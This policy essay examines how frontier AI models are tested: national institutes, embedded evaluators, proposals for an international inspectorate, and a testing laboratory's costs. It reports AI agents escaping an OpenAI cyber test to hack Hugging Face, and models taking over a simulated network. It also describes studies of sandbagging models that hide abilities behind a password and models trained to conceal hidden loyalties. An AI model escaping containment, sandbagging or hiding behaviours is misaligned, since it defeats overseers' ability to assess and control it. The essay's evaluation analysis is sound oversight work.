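AISI built the Zero Energy cyber range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a company network with three separately administered parts, automated protection on its machines and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's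 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At those prices the two sets of runs would have cost roughly $2,000 and $4,700, so the main expense was probably the staff who built the network. They will also have to replace the network much sooner than a laboratory replaces a mass spectrometer, because a test that new models always pass cannot show which of them is more capable.

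AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off a standard Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. But AISI thought that bigger budgets or a human steering the model could produce better results.

According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, AISI shared its findings with the Prime Minister before publishing them. OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. The public learned the result two weeks after the model went on the market. AISI can warn its government and publish its findings, but it has no power to delay a release.

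### Washington and Brussels

The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In late 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it and AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

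Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights. Government testers can choose which version of such a model to test, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards without asking anyone. No other kind of AI testing gives testers control as close to what IAEA chemists have over a vial once it reaches Seibersdorf. But the most capable models are closed. In July 2026 AISI estimated that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testers who worked only on open-weight models would therefore study some dangers several months after a closed model first created them.

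American developers can still decline testing. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a system for the government to examine frontier models before release, but made it voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who must report on the risks and opportunities of AI by early February 2027.

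The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models for the European Commission, can compel developers to cooperate. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks to the EU. The Commission may demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code, and may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

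These powers cover models that companies have placed on the EU market. It is much less clear whether they cover a model that a company outside Europe uses only internally, and some of the most serious recent incidents involved such models. A regulator also needs engineers to make use of a right to demand access. The IAEA found with its additional protocols that wider legal rights do not by themselves lead to wider conclusions.

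### METR and the limit of its measurements

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. It is best known for measuring "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

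To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, including long ones that the model often fails. If they have only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points, and the estimate could jump by many hours. The model has outgrown METR's tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra outgrew Zero Energy. Testers can solve this by writing longer tasks and paying skilled people to establish how long they take, which is slow and expensive.

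METR has also examined models that companies use only internally. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR learned more this way than it could have from released models, but each company could keep an awkward fact out of the public report by calling it confidential.

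### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI cyber test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who tested only the model OpenAI eventually released could not have caught this. It added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Similarly, Rokkasho has an on-site laboratory because results from samples sent to Seibersdorf would arrive too late.

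On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. At that point neither company had settled who would pay the evaluators or what they could publish.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR keeps the six apart from colleagues who work with Anthropic on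 other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are better than those of METR's earlier risk report, and they seem to be the result of hard negotiation. A few days before, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish.

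Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, while the nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

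Anthropic largely agrees with that principle. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

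OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but argued that the access falls short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI gives evaluators what each assessment needs, such as selected checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, rather than the general access of an employee. The assessments are also short:

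- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or two person-years of work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, during training and in internal use.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI and METR agreed in advance that the assessment would cover only that one.
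- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions and limits on its access affected its work, so readers can tell a clean result from an incomplete search.

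A stricter rule covers what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In October OpenAI fired three people, two of whom believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to tell evaluators about problems. METR had proposed private staff interviews that month, but these would reassure employees only if the company could not find out who had said what.

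### Outside auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Among other things, each company promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess whether its controls and monitoring operate as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the clause. An independent committee of the company's board is to receive the auditor's reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

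Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company therefore selects its own auditor and negotiates the fee, the scope and the right to publish. The auditor clause also doesn't protect auditors from dismissal. A US listed company that dismisses its financial auditor must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. The accord puts no such duty on an AI company that drops a critical evaluator. The company might not even need to dismiss the evaluator, because it could let a six-week or four-month agreement expire.

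Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules. Her Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), is subtitled "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair because the accord sets no qualifications for auditors. The OPCW, by contrast, regularly tests its designated laboratories and can suspend those that do badly.

OpenAI has presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. California sued the company in the same week, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to produce documents that it has no obligation to show an evaluator.

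The table compares the present arrangements. For the White House accord, it shows what follows from leaving the terms to each company.

| Body | Who chooses the model version | Who holds the weights | Whose computers run the test | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI or CAISI, closed model | The developer | The developer | The developer's for the model, the institute's for the test environment | The institute's government | The institute |
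| AISI or CAISI, open-weight model | The institute | Anyone who downloads them | The institute's, if it has enough chips | The institute's government | The institute |
| EU AI Office | The AI Office, among models on the EU market | The developer | Probably the developer's for the model | The EU | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, among the models it can access | Anthropic | Anthropic's | METR, under the plan for nonprofits | METR, after narrow redactions |
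| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic sets the access | Anthropic | Probably Anthropic's | Anthropic | Accenture, with narrower rights than METR |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI selects the models and checkpoints | OpenAI | OpenAI provides the computing power | OpenAI pays at least for the computing power | Apollo, after redactions |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company | The company | Whatever the contract provides | Probably the company | Whoever the contract allows |

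## Proposals for an international AI inspectorate, and the case against copying the IAEA

Today's testers depend on developers. To avoid this, an international agency would need the legal power to obtain models, and its own staff and computers to test them. People who propose such an agency have written much more about its powers than about its computers.

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" spread in mid-2023, when its supporters included the UN Secretary-General and the Pope. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), nobody offered a substantive plan at the time, and many critics attacked the idea. More detailed plans have followed. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mentions one by Robinson, who wants the United States and China to start negotiating at once so that a UN-convened agency can exist by 2028.

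### What the agency itself would do

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would give his proposed agency three tasks: writing safety standards, checking that countries follow them, and sharing the benefits of AI. National bodies such as AISI would test the models and agree on common methods. The agency would begin by comparing what companies publish with independent findings and trying out remote monitoring. Later, countries might let its auditors into data centres to check that facilities and processes met the standards. The agency would mostly evaluate measurements made by others, as the IAEA would have to do if it closed its Seibersdorf laboratories.

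The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, wants governments to stop the development of AI that is far more capable than humans. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 used 20 times as much, by Belfield's figures. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and a new Coalition Technical Body could monitor them.

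This body could ask for checkpoints of a model during training, and for the finished model. The treaty also provides for evaluations of these models, partly to check whether they are becoming more capable despite a ban on research, in which case the body could lower the limits. A checkpoint would be the closest equivalent to the IAEA's vial of dissolved fuel. But inspectors may not take storage devices or data away from the training site, and Scher and colleagues do not specify in their article on training where the body would run a checkpoint. They also want the body to coordinate reruns of work that data centres declare, but do not specify whose chips would be used. None of the seven technical divisions they list is called a laboratory, though the Director-General could add one.

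*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing an inspectorate's own computers. It sets out six layers of verification for rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. For three of these layers, inspectors could use security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

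The sensor layer works much like the IAEA's material balance. Suppose power use shows that a data centre's 10,000 chips were fully busy for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days. If the operator declares only 240,000 chip-days of work, it has to explain the other 60,000. To check that the declared work is genuine, inspectors would repeat parts of it on separate chips. Baker and colleagues think this would probably require small "trusted clusters", groups of chips that rival states can physically secure together. Such clusters could be a modest AI counterpart to the IAEA's Seibersdorf laboratories, although the states might own them jointly without any agency.

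The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly suggests "neutral data centers", which the parties would build and guard together, as one way to run sensitive computations without exposing national secrets. It devotes a single sentence to them and does not specify their size, staffing or cost.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. International organisations supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of cases under multilateral treaties but only 4.9% under bilateral ones, where states usually inspect each other. The paper therefore recommends a new inspectorate that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and visit sites when something looked wrong. The paper proposes no laboratory and does not explain who would test models.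 This is a serious gap because, as the paper notes, AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and they could not do that from electricity data.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the IAEA's tools without taking a side on whether AI needs an equivalent agency. She works through three of them, none of which involves measurement. She rates an AI version of the agency's database of public information as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre score low, because no existing body could demand them.

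| Proposal | Who would test models? | On whose computers? | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | National institutes | Left to the institutes | Remote monitoring, then audits |
| Scher and colleagues | The agency, for models of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Not specified in the articles on training and chip use | Tracking and continuous inspection |
| Baker and colleagues | States would verify test results | Possibly small clusters that rivals secure together | Built-in features, taps and sensors |
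| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Left open | Possibly neutral data centres | Main focus |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Silent | Silent | Remote monitoring and inspections |
| Krawec | No agency proposed | None in her three examples | Companies would list their hardware |

### Findings that nobody enforces

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, accepts that inspectors establish facts governments need, but worries about enforcement. When the OPCW found Syria in violation in 2021, it suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia supported Syria and stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council. Iran faced sanctions after the IAEA reported it, and these led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but the United States left that agreement in 2018 under President Trump. More accurate measurements would not have changed either outcome.

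Vetoes in the UN Security Council would probably block enforcement of an AI agency's findings more often than they have for the IAEA. The IAEA's major disputes were with Iraq, North Korea and Iran, none of which has a veto. The United States and China, which host most of the frontier developers, both have one. If inspectors found that an American or Chinese company had broken the rules, its government could block any action by the Council.

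Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states tend not to request challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of a suspected violator) when the suspect has a powerful patron. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. This might give inspectors access, but governments would still decide what to do about their findings.

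### Changes that inspectors would miss

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, Brundage supports the idea of such an agency, which makes his doubts harder to dismiss. He observes that the attacks happened even though almost nobody disputed the IAEA's main findings.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" that inspectors have trouble seeing. They can detect large-scale uranium enrichment much more easily than a decision to build a bomb. In AI, they might track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but not the top thousand. They might also fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature to speed up automated research.

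The speed of change could make this worse. The 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks a dangerous change in AI might take hours or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If he is right, an agency that took several weeks to test a model would be describing a system its developer had already changed. He suggests trustworthy AI auditors might help watch for such changes, but the agency would then have to test the auditors too.

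### Copying a model and counting uranium

The IAEA can keep accounts of plutonium because taking 8 kg from a plant leaves the plant with 8 kg less, which the material balance may show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and a trillion weights stored at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. The owner can also retrain a model after an inspector has tested it, often at a small fraction of the original cost, whereas turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes an enrichment plant.

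This is a very good argument against keeping accounts of models, but a much weaker one against testing them in a laboratory. Chemists at Seibersdorf have to worry whether a few grams represent the whole batch, but every copy of a model is identical, so a laboratory with the right file has a perfect sample. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone altered a single weight. But the laboratory could not prove that the developer had no other version.

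Supporters of an agency usually reply that inspectors should count chips, which nobody can copy. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training runs could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. He admits that there would be much less reason for his plans if AI progress stopped depending on ever more computing power.

AI development may come to depend less on large concentrations of chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ today. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would leave groups of that size unmonitored. They therefore also want to ban research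 that makes training more efficient, which would be much harder to police than data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also notes the risk that developers will learn to spread a training run over many sites.

Even if inspectors have the right model, testing it may not give a clear answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent method for detecting harm from AI before it happens. This objection applies when a model fails at a task in testing, but not when it succeeds. When AISI watched a model take over a simulated network, the test showed what the model could do about as clearly as a spectrometer shows the enrichment of a particle. A failure is as hard to interpret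 as a clean swipe sample, because the testers may have done too little to elicit the ability.

Governments may also be unwilling to pay for any of this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the common criticism that no event has united governments about AI as Hiroshima did about nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker expected states to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, though he thought this could change as the risks became more pressing.

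### An agency laboratory

If governments did create an inspectorate, they would have to decide who does the testing. The case for an agency laboratory is that the same international staff could choose the tests, run them and interpret the results without taking money from a developer or instructions from a government. The agency could also settle disputes between other testers, as the OPCW did in the Salisbury case.

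Developers could still influence the laboratory through its staff. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn $500,000 to $3 million. An evaluator who hopes to work for one of these developers has a reason not to offend it. Adopting the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment would strengthen this incentive, because all staff would need to find another job. The agency could bar staff from joining a developer for some years after leaving, but this would make recruitment even harder.

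The states that host the developers could control the laboratory through its governing body. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they would fund its regular budget. Challenge inspections would need both countries' consent, so each could block an inspection on its own territory.

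Another version of the treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so the five could not block one even by voting together. All parties would pay dues. These rules protect better against capture, but the United States and China may refuse to join a body that can outvote them. The IAEA's founders compromised between these positions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) counts 13 of the 35 seats on its Board as guaranteed to states with advanced nuclear technology, which gives those states a lot of influence but not a veto.

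### A network of national institutes

National institutes already have experience with frontier models, so an agency that relied on them could start work sooner and would need fewer computers. Belfield starts with a network of institutes from ten countries and the European Union. He suggests they could specialise, with one concentrating on biological risks, for example, and another on the inner workings of models. This would save money, but if only one institute could test for biological risks, no other could check its results.

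National AI institutes don't depend on developers for funding, but they do depend on them for access to models. A treaty could give the institutes a legal right to that access. The bigger danger is that host governments could control the institutes. The IAEA can send a country's samples to laboratories elsewhere. An AI agency could do the same only if, for example, the United States let a Japanese institute run the weights of American models. If the United States refused, the American institute would be testing American companies for a government that wants them to beat their Chinese rivals.

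Coding samples to hide their origin would help less with AI models than it does at the IAEA. Belfield expects governance to focus on five to ten companies, and an experienced tester could probably guess from a model's answers which of them had made it. China was also not a founding member of the network and has little reason to trust institutes run by its rivals.

### Accredited private auditors

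Private firms can pay market salaries and hire quickly, and an agency could use them without building much capacity of its own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that governments already rely on airlines to check passenger lists and on banks to check customers' identities. The French national AI commission has proposed a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

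An auditor with only five to ten possible clients is hurt much more by losing one than a bank is by losing a suspicious customer, so developers have more power over auditors than over any other kind of tester. Developers can also exploit differences between honest auditors. Suppose five firms each have an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the agency assigns one firm at random, the danger goes unnoticed 20% of the time. If the developer can consult all five in private and publish the most favourable report, the published report misses the danger 67% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one firm misses it.

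The agency could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself, paying them from a levy on all developers, and testing them regularly, as the OPCW tests its designated laboratories. It would need experts who could set good tests. Auditors would also still be subject to their own country's laws, so a government could forbid them to disclose their findings.

### Verification built into chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds chips particularly attractive where rivals have no auditor they all trust. Chips could record which model ran and on what data, so a developer would find it harder to give inspectors one version and use another. Some recent chips also support confidential computing, which would let a developer supply a secret model and an evaluator a secret set of questions, with each learning only the result. The board doubts that this would withstand every attack by a state.

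The board reports that expert estimates for getting stronger versions ready range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Baker and colleagues think chips could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but warn that verifiers may have to replace insecure chips and may not trust the suppliers.

Using chips for verification would shift some power from frontier developers to chip companies and their governments. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American national laboratory develop verification technology, partly through a defence contract with Nvidia. China would be unlikely to trust the result unless its own engineers could check the design for hidden access. Scher and colleagues would even allow mechanisms that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify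 and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them.

A chip can confirm that a given model answered a given set of questions, but people have to write the questions and judge from the answers whether the model is dangerous. An agency could therefore use chips to establish which model was being tested, and leave most of the testing to national institutes or to auditors it assigned. It would still need a small laboratory of its own to prepare the tests and repeat those whose results a government disputed.

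## What an AI agency's own testing laboratory would need, and its cost

Testing 40 models a year from ten developers would cost an AI agency roughly $39 million to $285 million a year. The estimate uses published prices and some assumptions about pay and chips. The range comes mostly from how often the laboratory repeats its tests.

### What the laboratory would receive

A chemist at Seibersdorf receives a vial. An AI tester might receive remote access to a model, a copy of its weights or the records of its training, and each allows different checks:

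| What testers receive | What they can check | What they still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to prompt the model | What it does when asked | Which model is answering, and whether it hides anything |
| Remote access that includes further training | Some abilities that prompting misses | Which model is answering |
| The weights | All of the above, in private and as often as they like | That the developer has no other version |
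| Training records | How much computing and what data the developer used | That there were no undeclared training runs |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. It also allows fine-tuning, in which testers train the model a little further on their own examples. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internal calculations.

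Black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that only a hidden trigger sets off. Deeper access gives more accurate results but makes it easier to steal a developer's secrets. For example, someone who collects enough of a model's token probabilities can work out details of its size and design.

A developer can offer many white-box tools over a remote connection while keeping the weights on its own servers. This would be convenient for both sides, but the agency would be working on the inspected party's premises, as the IAEA does at Rokkasho. The developer could also read every test question, so the agency could use its secret questions only once. The agency should therefore have a right to the weights, at least for the most capable models and for disputed results.

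Testers also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a longer test gives the developer more time to change the model before release.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the upper two levels are not yet technically feasible. An agency that checks the claims of rival governments would need those levels, so it would have to spend part of its early budget on research to make them feasible.

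### Showing that the tested model is the one in use

The file's digital fingerprint can show that nobody altered the weights on the way to the laboratory, but customers may be using a different file even if the developer is honest.

Companies often compress a model before they offer it to customers, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. Compression changes the model's fingerprint and can change its behaviour. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes that independent parties repeat the compression from a published recipe and report whether they get the same file, in a public log that nobody can erase. The recipe must specify even how the software rounds numbers, and the log must also identify one auxiliary data file that outsiders could not reproduce exactly. For a secret model, only the agency and laboratories it had approved could do this work.

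The agency can also send questions to the public service as a customer and check whether the answers fit the model it tested. *KBF* (2026) describes a test with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, which the model answers consistently but a cheaper one often answers differently. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. It used the developer's official service as its reference, but an agency may doubt that service, so it would need its own copy of the weights to compare against.

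A dishonest service might substitute a cheaper model for only a few requests. If it did so for 1% of them, and the agency could tell for certain which model had written each answer, 100 requests would give a 63% chance of catching it and 300 would give 95%. Real answers don't identify the model with certainty, so the agency would need more requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an honest company may run the same model with different settings, which an inspector must not mistake for a substitution.

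A determined company could evade detection more effectively by recognising the agency's questions and sending only those to the right model. The agency could make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and varying its questions. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined provider, and that secure hardware offered the strongest protection.

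If the company has to keep records, the agency can check much more precisely. A model usually picks each token partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. An inspector who knows the seed and has a reference copy can predict almost exactly what the model should write. *DiFR* (2025) used this to detect models compressed to 4 bits per weight. With 300 tokens, its AUROC was above 0.999. AUROC measures how well a test separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

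Small rounding differences between chips once limited such checks, because a cheat could blame them for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of these differences are predictable. Two machines gave results identical to the last bit if they had the same type of chip, software, number format and batch size (the number of requests a chip handles together). Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step. A few compression routines still gave random results. Cankaya also reproduced the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor, but for a model with only 4 billion weights, so this could be slow for a frontier model.

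The chain of custody has to cover a model's safeguards as well as its weights. AISI tests some models with their filters off, and OpenAI has responded that its released version was stricter. If the record lists the filters, instructions and tools used in each test, readers can tell which version of a model a result describes.

### Computers to run the model

Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, so any figure for the size of the laboratory's computers is an estimate. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need 1,050 GB of chip memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB, which would leave 78 GB for the data the model stores during a test. That is little memory if the laboratory wants to run many long tests at once.

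At two bytes per weight, which avoids some of the loss from compression, the model needs 2,100 GB and two servers. Training it takes far more memory because a common method also stores a correction and two running averages for each weight, which can bring the total to about 12 bytes per weight. For 1.05 trillion weights, that is 12,600 GB, or 12 servers with 96 chips in total. Lighter methods that train only a small set of added weights would fit on fewer servers.

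Renting twelve servers, with 96 chips in total, would cost about $2.5 million a year at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, which is not expensive by the AI industry's standards. An agency can therefore afford to hold and run almost any model it is likely to receive. It would spend much more on running enough tests to get reliable results.

Some developers design their models for other chips, such as Google's. The laboratory might have to rent those chips or convert the model to run on the chips it has, and conversion could change the test results. The developer should have to supply working software and a set of sample answers along with the weights, so that the laboratory can check its copy of the model before testing it.

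The machines should not be connected to the internet. AISI's tests in July 2026 showed how easily an AI agent can reach real targets from a connected machine.

### Testing for abilities a model hides

A spectrometer operator can check the instrument with a reference material of known composition. The nearest equivalent for AI is a model in which researchers have planted a hidden behaviour. If testers cannot find that behaviour, their failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that it has none.

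*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise, run by AISI staff and colleagues. One team prepared five versions of an open-weight model. Two were sandbagging, meaning they hid abilities they had, and three were not. The team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret password. It had also given some models odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the other team.

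A team of three or four testers spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading their answers and examining their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging the three that were not sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

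But when the testers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task, it returned to full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to tell the two apart. Recovering the abilities was still the most useful result, because an agency can find out how dangerous a model could be without knowing whether it was hiding anything. It's also a strong argument for letting the agency train the models it tests. One example may not always be enough, though, because models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that underperform for reasons of their own.

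In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours on a larger scale. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and could name up to ten suspected behaviours. It found the right one 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with its best tool, which used another model to write the beginnings of many different texts for the suspect model to complete.

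Tools that examined the inside of the model did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but hardly at all with those that had learned it from examples. Current tools of this kind are therefore a weak reason for an agency to demand a model's weights. Better reasons are that it could train the model, keep its test questions secret and check which version customers use.

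With a detection rate of 58%, an agency should report a clean result cautiously. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and testers find 58% of these behaviours and never report one that isn't there. If they find nothing in a model, the chance that it has such a behaviour falls only from 10% to about 4.5%. The true chance could be higher, because all the AuditBench models had a hidden behaviour and the study did not measure how often the agent would report one in a model without any.

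Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, so developers and testers can study them in advance. The laboratory would therefore need a secret set of models, which it could mix with real ones much as the IAEA hides control swipes among real swipes. The set should include models with no hidden problem, since false positives were the main failure in the AISI exercise. Several teams should build the set, so that testers don't learn to recognise one team's style. A model with 70 billion weights, the size used in both studies, fits on a single H200 at one byte per weight, so a large collection would be cheap to run.

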